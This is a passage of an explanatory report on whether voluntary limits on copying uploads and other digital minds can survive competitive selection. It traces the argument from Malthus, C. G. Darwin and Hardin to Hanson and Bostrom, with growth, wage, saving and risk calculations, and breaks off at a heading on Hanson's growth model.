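# Competitive selection against voluntary restraint in copying digital minds

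## What is the argument that voluntary restraint in copying must fail?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Engineers might build one from scratch, as artificial intelligence, or make an upload (also called an emulation), which is a working model of a particular person's brain. No human upload exists. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described how one might be made. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would turn the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strength of each connection between them. A large enough computer would then run the map, using models of how neurons behave. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared this to moving a program to a new type of machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as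 long as she knows the language it is written in. Uploading likewise requires a good model of brain cells but not a theory of intelligence.

Once a mind is software, copying it costs little. A technician copies the mind's state from one computer to another while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. A human child takes about fifteen years to mature and usually longer to learn a profession, whereas a copy starts with the original's skills. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer whose copy can practice immediately, needing only a computer, power and some clients. The growth of such a population would therefore depend on how fast factories make hardware and on who is willing to pay for it. Bostrom estimated that the population could double in days or less, and noted that artificial intelligences could multiply as quickly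 as uploads.

A lineage is a digital mind and all the copies descended from it. A free-copying lineage makes a new copy whenever the copy would earn at least subsistence, the income that just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep a mind needs to keep running and working. A restrained lineage chooses to make fewer copies than it could afford, perhaps because its members like being rich, or because they think a world of few comfortable minds is better than a world of many poor ones. Restraint that others enforce on a lineage is called imposed restraint. The distinction matters because a lineage can drop a limit that it set for itself.

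The argument is that even if most lineages were inclined to limit their copying, their restraint would not keep the population down for long, because of selection. Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that occurs because types that pass on their traits grow at different rates. It doesn't require anyone to plan it or change their mind. Lineages that copy freely come to make up most of the population, which ends in a Malthusian condition, growing until typical income is close to subsistence. On the strongest version of the argument, only a singleton could prevent this. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of the leading powers, or a shared moral code that included the means of its own enforcement.

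### Origins in the debate over human population

Almost all of this reasoning is older than the idea of uploading. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Robert Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically while the food supply grows only arithmetically. In the first edition, every check that kept the population within the food supply was a form of misery or vice, and labourers seemed unable to stay above subsistence. The radical philosopher William Godwin objected that labourers in civilised countries plainly lived above it. Malthus conceded the point in the second edition and added another check, which he called moral restraint: delaying marriage until one can support a family, and staying chaste until then.

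Malthus thought this restraint was a duty, though he did not expect most people to practise it. His doubt was about how many would comply, so improvement was still possible. If more people complied, there would be fewer mouths to feed and wages would be higher. Bostrom points out that Malthus, in the second edition, described the prospects as not very bright but far from hopeless.

Charles Galton Darwin, a theoretical physicist and grandson of the naturalist, argued in *The Next Million Years* (1952) that people increase up to the limit of their food. Contraception would not change this, because those who limited their births would give way to those who did not. He reckoned that a passably well-fed population doubles every hundred years, which multiplies it 1,024 times in ten centuries. Time's *Million-Year Prophecy* explained that Darwin treated people in very large numbers as a physicist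 treats the molecules of a gas, which are individually unpredictable but obey simple laws as a mass. According to Time, he thought that only drastic action by a strong world government could hold numbers down, and that no such government was likely to last more than a few centuries. *A Depressing World* (1952), a review of the book in The Spectator, complained of several fallacies but did not name them.

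Darwin (1953) gave the fullest account of the mechanism in *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, a short reply to a critic. Frederick Osborn, a retired general, had told the Planned Parenthood Federation that population would regulate itself if every couple planned its family as it pleased. Darwin asked his readers to imagine a perfect contraceptive, a cheap pill available to everyone. Those who take the pill will tend to have smaller families than those who refuse it, so refusing has a biological advantage. He then described two ways parents could pass this refusal on to their children.

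Large families can be passed on through belief. Most children adopt their parents' creed, so members of a religion that forbids the pill will have the largest families, and their children will have large families too. Large families can also be passed on through instinct. Until now, Darwin wrote, the species had relied on the sexual instinct to keep going, but contraception had broken the link between sex and children. That leaves the direct wish for children, which varies greatly between people. Those who feel it most strongly will have the most children, and if the wish is heritable it will spread. Darwin expected this to take thousands of years. He saw contraception as a palliative, like a drug that eases an elderly patient's last years. He called his argument "thermodynamic", meaning that it rested on general principle rather than immediate experience, and he accepted that it would fail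 if contraception turned out not to reduce family size.

Darwin was writing in the *Eugenics Review* and was ready to accept compulsory contraception for criminals and people he called feeble-minded. The selection argument requires only a trait that affects the number of descendants and that descendants tend to share, so it does not depend on these views.

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). The best-known part of the paper is about incentives. A herdsman who adds one more animal to a common pasture keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so he adds it, and the other herdsmen do the same. Hardin answered the natural response, an appeal to the herdsmen's consciences, in a section titled "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating", where he turned to Darwin.

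Hardin wrote that some people will respond to an appeal to limit their families more than others. Those who respond less will produce a larger fraction of the next generation, and the difference will grow with each generation. He quoted *Can Man Control His Numbers?* (1960), which Darwin wrote for the centenary of his grandfather's *Origin of Species*. Darwin supposed that the process might take hundreds of generations, but that *Homo contracipiens*, the variety of human that uses contraception, would eventually die out and be replaced by *Homo progenitivus*, the variety that wants offspring.

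Hardin made two further points that later writers on digital minds needed. First, he said that the desire for children, or the conscience that restrains it, need be hereditary "only in the most general formal sense", so it can pass through genes or upbringing. He argued that if attitudes could not be passed on by teaching, education would have no purpose. Second, he said that the reasoning covers every case in which society asks people who exploit a commons to hold back for the general good. An appeal to conscience works only on people who have one, and where attitudes affect who leaves descendants, it selects against conscience. Hardin therefore wanted what this report calls imposed restraint, rather than voluntary restraint. His model for this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" was taxes, which nobody enjoys and which would favour people without a conscience if they were voluntary.

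One part of Hardin's case does not carry over to digital minds. He thought overbreeding was a public problem only because the welfare state pays for it. If every family had to live on its own resources, parents who had more children than they could feed would lose them to hunger and leave fewer descendants. A free-copying lineage needs no such subsidy because it makes only copies that can support themselves, and according to the argument it still outgrows its neighbours.

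### The application to digital minds

The process is slow in humans, as Darwin admitted, and much else can happen over hundreds of generations. Copying removes this delay. Hanson saw this early. In *Down and Out in Nanoland*, a message posted to a nanotechnology newsgroup on 31 December 1990, Hanson (1990) made what he called an "outrageous claim" that most people may live near the edge of poverty once nanotechnology provides the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom.

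He divided the future into three ages. In the first, machines that can build almost anything make wealth grow much faster than population, and nearly everyone lives better than today. In the second, people can upload. Since a copy costs little, those who wish to can now multiply faster than total wealth does, and Hanson had no doubt that some would wish to. Average wealth per copy then drops, perhaps until most copies are poor. By poor he meant something quite specific. Such a mind has most of its capital tied up in the body it runs on, accepts harsh and alien working conditions, and has to watch its money closely, because bankruptcy means erasure. (About the third age, in which artificial intelligence catches up with human minds, or people learn to modify and merge minds, Hanson found it very hard to say anything.)

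None of this had to affect people who were already rich when uploading began. If they avoided copying, Hanson wrote, they "may live like kings". But he then went beyond Malthus and asked where most of the economy would be. He thought it plausible that the fastest way to grow capital would be to put most of it into copies. A single mind in charge of a billion simple digging machines would mine an asteroid less well than a thousand or a million minds with half as many machines. If that is right, those who keep to one or two very rich copies will be a shrinking part of the economy, and change will be driven from elsewhere. Hanson said he might copy himself, since he wanted some influence over the long-term future. He ended by asking readers to find the mistake in his argument.

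The 1994 essay takes the same idea further. It argues that a few willing copiers are enough to pull down pay across a whole trade, and it explicitly describes selection on values. Uploads who are "overly shy about copying" end up with a smaller share of total wealth and of all minds. Hanson adds that uploads who copy wildly, just because they like having many copies of themselves, gain numbers for a while but also lose in the long run, because their copies do not earn enough. Selection favours the lineage that gets the best long-term return on its money, whether it puts that money into copies, skills or rest. This is why the definition of a free-copying lineage given above refers to copies that can pay their way rather than to as many copies as possible.

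Hanson was fairly relaxed about the prospect. He advised readers who did not want to be copied in large numbers to get used to the thought of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", and he preferred a tax on copying to a ban. He said a ban would require a world government or strong agreements among many countries, because otherwise some country would develop uploads anyway and the ban would only delay them. Even under a world government, he said, people might copy in secret.

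Bostrom, who circulated a draft of his paper in 2001, was more alarmed. He thought incomes had been high for the last two centuries because people want fewer children than they could support and because humans reproduce slowly, and he considered both conditions temporary. Without them, population growth can overtake economic growth. If uploads reproduced without limit, he thought, the change to a Malthusian era could be almost instantaneous. He worried more about which kinds of minds would win. If hard, joyless work gives a competitive advantage, minds that spend time on friendship, art or play will lose ground to minds that do not, and in his bleakest scenario the winners are not even conscious. He concluded that only a singleton could control such a process. He saw no strong reason either to assume that any of this would happen or to rule it out.

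### The premises and the conclusions

None of these authors set the argument out as a numbered list. Put together from their writings, it has five premises.

1. **Lineages differ in their willingness to copy.** Most of them may be reluctant. It is enough that a few are not, and Bostrom thought it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure if this helped them to multiply.
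2. **Copies inherit the difference.** A copy of a mind that is willing to copy is itself willing to copy. Inheritance here has Hardin's formal sense, though the channel is much more exact than genes or upbringing: Hanson expected values to pass from upload to copy far more reliably than from parent to child.
3. **Free copying brings faster growth.** In numbers of minds this is nearly true by definition. In wealth it is a claim about economics, namely that money put into copies grows faster than money put into anything else, and Hanson's asteroid miners are an illustration of it.
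4. **Resources are finite.** Space does not remove the limit. Bostrom noted that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would add resources more slowly than an unconstrained population can add members.
5. **Nobody stops the free copiers.** No law, treaty or force holds them back, and the restrained lineages do no more than set an example.

Writers usually present what follows as a single gloomy package. It contains three conclusions, and each can hold or fail without the others.

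**Restrained lineages lose share.** This requires that lineages differ in restraint, that copies inherit the difference, that free copiers grow faster, and that nobody interferes. It does not require finite resources, since the faster-growing group would become an ever larger fraction of the total even if resources were unlimited. Bostrom distinguished two senses in which one type can outcompete another. In the stronger sense, the losers run out of resources and disappear. In the weaker sense, they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and its wealth steadily shrink. The argument concludes only that restrained lineages are outcompeted in the weaker sense. They need not become poor or die out, so the conclusion is compatible with Hanson's kings on their estates.

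The conclusion that typical income falls to subsistence depends on finite resources, because incomes fall only if minds multiply faster than the wealth that supports them. It does not depend on differences between lineages, since incomes would also fall if every lineage copied freely. Shares can also shift between lineages without general poverty. Hanson considered the case in which almost no capable upload thinks a copy worth making below a certain wage. Copying would then stop at that wage, which might be well above subsistence, although the lineages most willing to copy would by then have taken over most of the work. He doubted that values would stay fixed for long enough to keep wages there, but that claim needs a separate defence.

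**Only a singleton or binding global coordination can prevent this.** This claim about remedies requires a step beyond the five premises, which Bostrom supplied. A country or bloc that limits copying at home still competes with others that do not, so selection resumes among the countries and blocs themselves. Someone could accept both forecasts but reject this step, on the ground that a smaller coalition, or a good enough defence of what one already owns, would be sufficient. Bostrom also left room to accept the step but doubt the forecasts, since he argued only that if the bad outcome is the default, nothing short of a singleton will avert it. Charles Galton Darwin, who thought that only a world government could limit human numbers, did not believe that one would last.

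## How quickly would free-copying lineages take over, and what exactly is selected?

The claim that restrained lineages lose share comes down to a short calculation. Suppose the free-copying lineages have F members between them at the start and the restrained lineages have R. The free copiers grow at a constant rate r_f and the others at a lower constant rate r_r. After a time t the two groups number F·e^(r_f·t) and R·e^(r_r·t), where e is the constant 2.718. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio between them:

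(F/R) × e^((r_f − r_r)·t)

Biologists use the same formula for competing microbes. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, calls the difference r_f − r_r the selection coefficient. While it stays constant, the ratio grows exponentially, and the faster group's share of the total rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off near 100%. Cancer researchers also use the formula. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* applies it to pairs of cell lines to predict, from their separate growth rates, how fast one will gain on the other.

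The speed at which one lineage displaces another depends only on the difference between their growth rates. Chevin made this point to correct experimenters, who often report the ratio instead. A lineage growing at 2% a year displaces one growing at 1% exactly as fast as a lineage growing at 11% displaces one growing at 10%. Fast growth therefore does not protect a restrained lineage if its rivals are ahead by the same margin.

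Suppose free copiers make up 0.1% of all minds, or one for every 999 others. To reach half, the ratio of free copiers to other minds has to grow 999-fold. The natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so this takes 6.9 divided by the gap in growth rates. If free copiers double every month, they grow at a rate of 0.693 a month, and if everyone else grows by 3% a year, their rate is about 0.0025 a month. The free copiers then reach half in ten months. If the gap is only one percentage point a year, they need about 690 years.

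| Growth of the two groups | From 0.1% to half | From one in a million to half | From 0.1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copiers double monthly, the rest grow 3% a year | 10 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| Free copiers double yearly, the rest grow 3% a year | 10 years | 21 years | 17 years |
| Gap of ten percentage points a year | 69 years | 138 years | 115 years |
| Gap of one percentage point a year | 690 years | 1,380 years | 1,150 years |

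Making free copiers a thousand times rarer at the start only doubles the time they need to reach half the population, so the argument still holds even if almost everyone is inclined to hold back. The change is also easy to miss until late, because five months into the ten-month takeover, free copiers are still only about 3% of the population.

The size of the gap affects how far the calculation can be trusted. Over 690 years, laws and technology would change, and the values of both groups probably would too, so a calculation that holds the gap constant for that long is a poor forecast. Ten months leaves little time for anything to intervene.

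### How long the gap could last

Monthly doubling can't continue for long, because every copy needs hardware. But free copiers need relatively little extra hardware to reach half the population. If one in every thousand minds is a free copier at the start, ten months later there are 1,024 free copiers and 999 other minds, so total hardware has only had to double. Going from half to 99% in the next seven months would require the total population to grow about fiftyfold. If factories can't keep up, this second stage will take longer than the table shows.

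Whether free-copying lineages keep gaining share as growth levels off depends on whether they and restrained lineages face the same population limit. Chevin simulated two types of organism that grow at slightly different speeds. When both types level off at the same population size, the selection coefficient falls to zero as they approach it, and their shares stop changing. When the faster type can also sustain a larger population, the coefficient stays constant and the faster type keeps gaining. Free-copying lineages look more like the second case, because they keep making copies at incomes where restrained lineages stop. But unlike a microbe, a restrained lineage that owns its hardware can keep it when hardware becomes scarce. From then on, free copiers can gain only by buying hardware, taking it, or claiming new resources first.

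The labour market could also slow selection. Hanson expected that absorbing new workers would take time, since every job is a little different and people learn most jobs by watching co-workers. But he thought investors would speed selection up. Lenders want borrowers who will repay, and the best prospects are capable people willing to work hard for low pay and be copied many times. Lenders would look for such people from the start, so selection wouldn't depend on chance to produce them, as it does in biological evolution.

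### Share of heads and share of wealth

The formula works for anything that grows, including money, and a lineage's share of minds can change very differently from its share of wealth. Suppose two lineages each start with one mind and the same fortune. If one divides its fortune among a thousand copies, it has 99.9% of the minds but still only half the wealth. If the copies earn only what they cost, the lineage's wealth never grows.

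A lineage could still benefit from making up a large share of the population. Hanson noted that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes once people can copy themselves, and a lineage that could win elections by splitting might vote itself a larger share of the wealth. Under secure property rights, though, a lineage needs wealth, not numbers, to buy the hardware for its next generation of copies.

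A lineage grows in both numbers and wealth when its copies earn more than they cost. Suppose the hardware for a copy costs 100, upkeep (including replacing worn-out parts) costs 50 a year, and the copy earns 70 a year. The lineage then makes 20 a year on an outlay of 100. If it spends all its profits on more copies, and there is enough work at the same pay, its numbers and wealth both grow by 20% a year. If a restrained lineage's wealth grows by only 5% a year, free copiers who start with 0.1% of the two lineages' combined wealth would own half of it after about 52 years, which is much longer than ten months but still within a human lifetime.

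If the copy's pay fell to 55 a year, the copy would return 5%, the same as the restrained lineage's other investments. The free-copying lineage would then keep growing in population without gaining a larger share of the wealth. So free copying makes a lineage's wealth grow faster only while copies return more than other investments.

A lineage doesn't need savings to start copying. Hanson counted the ability to earn wages as a form of capital, and argued that a copy could begin life owing money for its hardware and still find life worth living if wages were high enough. Part of the gain then goes to the lender. Hanson thought that ordinary people who owned shares in such lenders could get steadily richer while copies took over their jobs. The copied lineages would then soon make up most of the population, but their share of the wealth would depend on the terms of the loans.

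### Losing share while keeping everything

Restrained lineages could lose share of both population and wealth without anyone taking anything from them. This is the weaker of Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted, and it can look mild. In the fastest example above, by the time restrained minds have fallen to 1% of the population, their number has grown by about 4%.

Bostrom nevertheless called even the weaker outcome a disaster. He was describing competition between "eudaemonic agents", his term for minds that are conscious and enjoy some things for their own sake, and minds that only maximise their own spread. He compared the maximisers to a ravaging fire, because they would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to more meaningful purposes. He accepted that strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already owned. But most of the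 universe has no owner, and the maximisers, being more efficient, would eventually reach it first.

How much of this applies to restrained lineages depends on who the free copiers are. In Bostrom's scenarios the winners are joyless or not even conscious, so whatever they acquire is wasted. If the free copiers are instead people much like the members of restrained lineages, only more willing to be copied, it isn't obvious that anything of value is lost, and a restrained lineage that cares mainly about its own members may not object. Bostrom also doubted that the weaker outcome would be stable, because eudaemonic agents might not be able to stop much stronger competitors from eventually seizing their property. If they couldn't, the weaker outcome would eventually turn into the stronger one.

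### Why the most prolific lineages also lose

Hanson expected the least restrained copiers to lose in the long run, along with those who limit their copying, although the calculation so far might suggest that the fastest copiers win.

Suppose two lineages each have savings of 1,000 and enough good work for 50 copies. Ignoring the price of hardware, each copy costs 10 a year to run and earns 12 from this work. Any further copies would have to take worse work that pays 8. The careful lineage runs 50 copies, makes 100 a year, and has 1,500 after five years. The reckless lineage runs 200. Its first 50 make 100 a year, but the other 150 lose 300, so its savings are gone after five years. For those five years it has four times as many copies as its rival, but then it has to shut down 150 of them and has nothing to invest when the next opportunity comes.

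Hanson expected uploads to give up "frills", meaning spending that does not contribute its share to long-term productivity. He thought children would probably be one of these frills, because even if technicians learned to upload a child's brain and model its growth, raising a child would rarely be profitable when an adult can be copied at once. He didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, though, because selection favours long-term return rather than numbers.

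The lineage with the best return might even limit its own numbers. Hanson compared trained uploads to software, which firms sell well above the cost of an extra copy to recover its development cost. A lineage that had paid for expensive training might want to decide centrally how many copies to make, so that its members didn't undercut each other. It would make fewer copies than could support themselves, but it would do so for profit.

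### The selection of preferences

Robin Hanson supported this part of the essay with a model of ordinary human families by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) examines which preferences natural selection would leave in a population whose size depends on how its members live. In the model's equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness that resources allow, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain.

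In the model, such people follow what economists call the golden rule of saving, rather than having as many children as possible and saving nothing. The golden rule is the rate of saving that gives the highest level of consumption that successive generations can sustain. Saving nothing would leave the next generation without tools or buildings, while saving nearly everything would leave the current one with hardly anything to live on. People who follow the rule act as if they gave the welfare of every later generation the same weight as their own. A large population and careful saving go together in the model because what each generation leaves behind supports the next.

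Hansson and Stuart link saving to fitness by assuming that people who consume more also leave more descendants, as the economist Jason Collins (2011) points out in *Consumption and fitness*. Selection then works against families that save too much or too little, because they have less to consume in the long run. Collins also notes that the model works only if savings are safe from theft, since there is little point in saving what a neighbour will take. The same would be true for lineages of digital minds.

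Real people don't fit the model very well. Collins (2013) reports in *Natural selection and saving* that saving rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden rule, though rates in Asia come closer. In *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, Collins, Baer and Weber (2016) review a related idea from Gandolfi and colleagues (2002), that people who have few children and leave each of them a lot of money will have more descendants in the long run. The evidence cited in the review is mostly against this idea. People with many children tend to have children who also have large families, and a 1995 study by Kaplan and colleagues found that men were not maximising their number of grandchildren.

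Wealthier humans do not reliably have more descendants. Hanson's argument is stronger for uploads on this point, because uploads can buy descendants by paying for copies of themselves. An upload can spend the same money on a copy, training or a holiday, and a lineage that chooses badly will be able to afford fewer copies later.

Copying may also favour more patience than sexual reproduction does. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Rogers (1994) calculated that evolution should have led humans to discount the future by a factor of two per generation, or about 2% a year. The factor is two because a mother shares only half her genes with her daughter, so selection favours a sacrifice only if the daughter gains at least twice what the mother loses. An exact copy shares everything with its original, so this reason for impatience disappears. In *Evolved Preferences*, a message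 to a mailing list, Hanson (1997) cited work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley for the view that asexual reproduction selects for the greatest possible patience and the most accurate beliefs. He imagined a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability).

*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) examines when markets shift wealth towards people with correct beliefs. It finds that they do if, among other conditions, people can trade claims on every possible event, people are equally patient, and total consumption stays within bounds. The result can fail when some of those claims can't be traded or when consumption grows too quickly. An economy of uploads that doubled every few months might well exceed those bounds, so the result may not hold there.

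Hanson later raised a more practical difficulty. In the blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he argued that nations, religions and firms have competed for so long that selection should have produced some that invest for the distant future. Yet financial returns have long been well above the rate of economic growth, which suggests that hardly anyone is using this cheap way to buy future influence. He considered three explanations: human genes still set the rate at which institutions discount the future, people are bad at long-term plans and apt to steal what others have put aside, or cultures have been slow to find ways of saving that they can trust. He leaned towards the third. A lineage of copies with shared values might trust its own managers more easily, but that is a guess, and the institutions we can observe so far show little sign of selection for long-term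 return.

### Risk

A lineage also has to decide how much to stake on ventures that may fail. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that selection should favour values that are roughly risk-neutral over the long term, which seems to imply values "roughly logarithmic in returns to short independent periods". Long-term risk neutrality and short-term logarithmic values are compatible, though they sound contradictory.

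If a venture multiplies the money put into it by 2 or by 0.4 with equal chance, the average multiplier is 1.2, a gain of 20%. But a lineage that stakes everything it has in every round will typically lose wealth, because a win and a loss together multiply its wealth by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. The typical multiplier per round is the square root of 0.8, about 0.894, so its wealth shrinks by about 11% a round. After ten rounds with five wins, the lineage has about a third of what it started with, although a few very lucky sequences raise the average over all possible outcomes sixfold. After a hundred rounds, about one lineage in ten would have more than it started with, and after a thousand rounds, fewer than one in 100,000 would.

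Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, give a similar example with a coin flip that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, while typical wealth shrinks. They argue that when gains and losses multiply, people should look at the average change in the logarithm of wealth, because a person's growth rate converges to it over a long run. This is the sense of "logarithmic" in Hanson's footnote. A lineage that cares only about its wealth in the distant future has to care about the logarithm of its wealth in each round until then.

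A lineage does better by staking less on the venture. If it stakes a third of its wealth each time and keeps the rest safe, it multiplies its wealth by 4/3 when it wins and by 0.8 when it loses. Its wealth then grows by about 3.3% a round, the best that any constant fraction can achieve. If it stakes more than two thirds, its wealth shrinks. The same reasoning applies when the venture is making copies for a new line of work, so an extra copy can have a positive expected return and still reduce the lineage's long-run growth.

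Having many copies changes the calculation. Peters and Gell-Mann mention that the plain average can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources, but they set this case aside because they are interested in individuals. A lineage may be such a group. If a thousand copies each put an equal share of the lineage's wealth into a separate venture and pool the results after every round, about half win and the lineage grows by close to 20%. The lineage can stake all its wealth without much danger, provided the ventures succeed or fail independently.

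That condition is hard for copies to meet. A thousand identical minds with the same information will tend to make the same bet, and a million contract lawyers descended from one person will all lose their income if clients stop wanting that kind of lawyer. *Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins 2013) illustrates the problem with people who reproduce asexually and have an even chance of having no children or two. If each person's luck is separate, a large population stays about the same size. If everyone has the same luck, the whole population doubles or vanishes in each generation, and it has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting ten generations. Hanson (1997) drew the same distinction in a follow-up to his message on evolved preferences, arguing that selection should leave a large population with very little aversion to risks that strike individuals separately, but with strong,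 logarithmic aversion to risks that strike everyone together.

Shared risk may also affect patience. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that when risks are independent, selection favours people who discount the future at a rate equal to population growth plus the death rate. When a whole population's survival is uncertain, selection favours a higher discount rate. If copies tend to fail together, the surviving lineages might be less patient than Hanson expected.

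Selection can favour risk-taking when offspring inherit their parent's good or bad luck. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) models this case, which could arise if offspring copied how their parent found food. In the paper's example, each individual has a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance of having no offspring, so the average birth rate is 0.5%. The population grows at that rate if luck is not inherited, but the paper's formula gives growth of about 4.1% a year if luck is inherited and each individual draws a new birth rate about once a century. Growth is faster because lucky families multiply and pass on their luck, so they soon make up most of the population. Selection in this model favours individuals who avoid most gambles but accept those with a small chance of a very large prize.

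Copies inherit success more fully than children do, because they start with everything the original has learned. A lineage might therefore benefit from trying many long shots with a few copies each, then making more copies of those that succeed. Most attempts would fail, and their copies would run out of money and be erased. Hanson thought many people would refuse to take part because of this, while others would see erasure as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. He expected selection to favour the second group.

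### What "copying without limit" can mean

Even the lineages that selection favours would therefore limit their copying at any given time. They would stop when the next copy would earn less than the same money could earn elsewhere, or when making it would leave too small a reserve. They would have no further limit based on taste or conscience. Restraint here means turning down copies that would have made the lineage's wealth grow faster in the long run.

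It may be hard to tell from the outside whether a lineage sacrifices anything by limiting its copying. A lineage with a few dozen members and a lot of money is making a sacrifice if it holds back on principle, but not if it is waiting for a better opportunity or protecting the price of its skills.

The wealth a restrained lineage gives up is the difference between the return on the copies it didn't make and the return on whatever it did with the money instead. If copies return 20% a year and the next best investment returns 5%, free copiers who start with 0.1% of the wealth own half of it in about 52 years. If the next best investment returns 19%, they need more than 800 years. The gap in returns is likely to be largest when copies are few and well paid, and it tends to shrink as free copiers add more copies to the labour market.

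## Why would incomes fall to subsistence?

Every new copy has to find work, and the more copies there are in a trade, the less each can charge. Hanson's 1994 essay works through this argument using the example of a single contract lawyer, and most later accounts repeat its steps in some form.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an upload who practises contract law and does not mind whether there are more minds like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start without them. He thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. Whether it would depends on whether its wages, plus the interest on any savings it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living.

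Suppose contract lawyers earn 200 a year and one of them thinks life is worth living on 40. A copy of her could start with no savings, or even in debt. If a lender buys the hardware and the copy repays 30 a year, the copy needs a wage of only 70. The lender could be the original or anyone else, and Hanson thought the deal might look more like a joint investment than a simple loan. The original may also enjoy the company of copies but dislike the competition. These feelings raise or lower the minimum wage at which she would agree to be copied, but they don't eliminate it.

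A lawyer who reasons this way will keep agreeing to new copies as long as the wage stays above 70. Each copy takes clients from lawyers already in the trade, so the wage falls. A second upload, who thinks life is worth living on 25, would accept any wage above 55 with the same loan. When the wage reaches 70, the first lawyer stops copying, but the second continues until it reaches 55. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those now working are copies of one person.

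Hanson concluded that "even a few such uploads" would bring the wage down to about the lowest that any of them accepts. By "a few" he meant too many to conspire to keep their wages high. He later gave Gizmodo a formula for the resulting wage: the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two uploads to compete for the job. If training costs a million and there are 100,000 copies, it adds only 10 to what each copy must earn over its career. The last term matters because a lineage with no rivals in a trade can keep its price high, which gives a second lineage a reason to train its own workers for that trade.

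The process would not reach every trade at once. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large family of copies might also do badly at creative work because its members think alike. That sameness could be an advantage in contract law, since a client who has dealt with one copy knows what to expect from the next. If no upload knew a trade, copies could borrow money to learn it, provided the wage covered the cost of learning.

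### Values and subsistence as stopping points

Copying could stop when wages fall so low that almost no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making, which Hanson called a values limit. Otherwise it continues to what he called a subsistence limit, where uploads who spent less would earn too little to cover even their reduced spending. For example, an upload who cuts her spending from 50 to 45 might run on worse hardware or rest too little, and earn only 40. Subsistence therefore includes any rest and comfort that pays for itself.

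Hanson agreed that copying would stop at the values limit if typical values stayed as they are now, because few people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages. But as with the two lawyers, the people willing to work for the least would set the wage, and most uploads would soon be copies of them and share their values.

Incomes would fall further only if values changed within a lineage. Hanson expected some values to change with age or under hard conditions, and thought that members of a million-copy family would try especially hard to differ from each other. If one of them came to accept 50, her copies would undercut the rest. He also warned that someone might use drugs or even torture to change an upload's values, restarting from the same saved state after each attempt. He did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

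The first part of this argument is stronger because it requires only differences that already exist between people. The second part requires values to keep drifting until they reach the subsistence limit, and how far they must drift depends on who the first uploads are. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested on Econlib (2016) that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics with little personal life. He meant this as a criticism of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* ("em" is Hanson's later word for an upload), which bases many of its predictions on how ordinary humans behave. But if Caplan is right, the values limit starts close to subsistence and little drift is needed.

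*The Age of Em* predicts wages near the full cost of the hardware that runs an em's brain, in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib. How near is less clear. In a 2016 review of the book, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and finds hints of 50%, because ems keep some ability to restrain competition over wages. At that level, an em could spend a third of its income on things it does not need.

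### Population growth against output growth

The lawyer's story concerns one trade. For a whole economy, Bostrom compares the growth rates of output and population. Average income is total output divided by population, so it rises only if output grows faster. If output grew tenfold in a year while the number of minds doubled every month, average income would fall by more than 99%.

If lineages had to pay for their own copies, lenders would stop lending as wages approached the cost of running a mind, and copying would slow to the pace at which the economy could support new minds. A guaranteed income would remove this limit, because even a copy that earned nothing could live on it. Bostrom wrote that such a programme would "very quickly go bankrupt" if it allowed unlimited reproduction, however fast the economy grew.

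Suppose the first claimants cost the programme 0.01% of total output. If their number doubles every month and output does not grow, after a year there are 4,096 times as many claimants, costing 41% of output. During the fourteenth month they would cost all of it. If output grew tenfold every year, this would happen only about five months later. To keep up permanently, output would also have to double every month.

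*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) applies this to a universal basic income, which many people propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans, an equal payment would have to shrink as they multiply, until no human could live on it. Giving the money where it does the most good would not help humans either, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

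They suggest that a society could impose restraint by requiring anyone who makes a copy to post a bond large enough to meet the copy's needs, or by rationing permits to reproduce. They think we would do the same to humans if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. A bond would protect the public budget but not necessarily wages, since copies that can support themselves would still compete for work.

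Paying every new mind from a common fund also changes which lineages grow, because lineages that restrain their copying would be paying for their rivals' copies. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, includes a comment that continual redistribution takes from groups that limit their numbers and gives to groups that do not.

### Hanson's growth model

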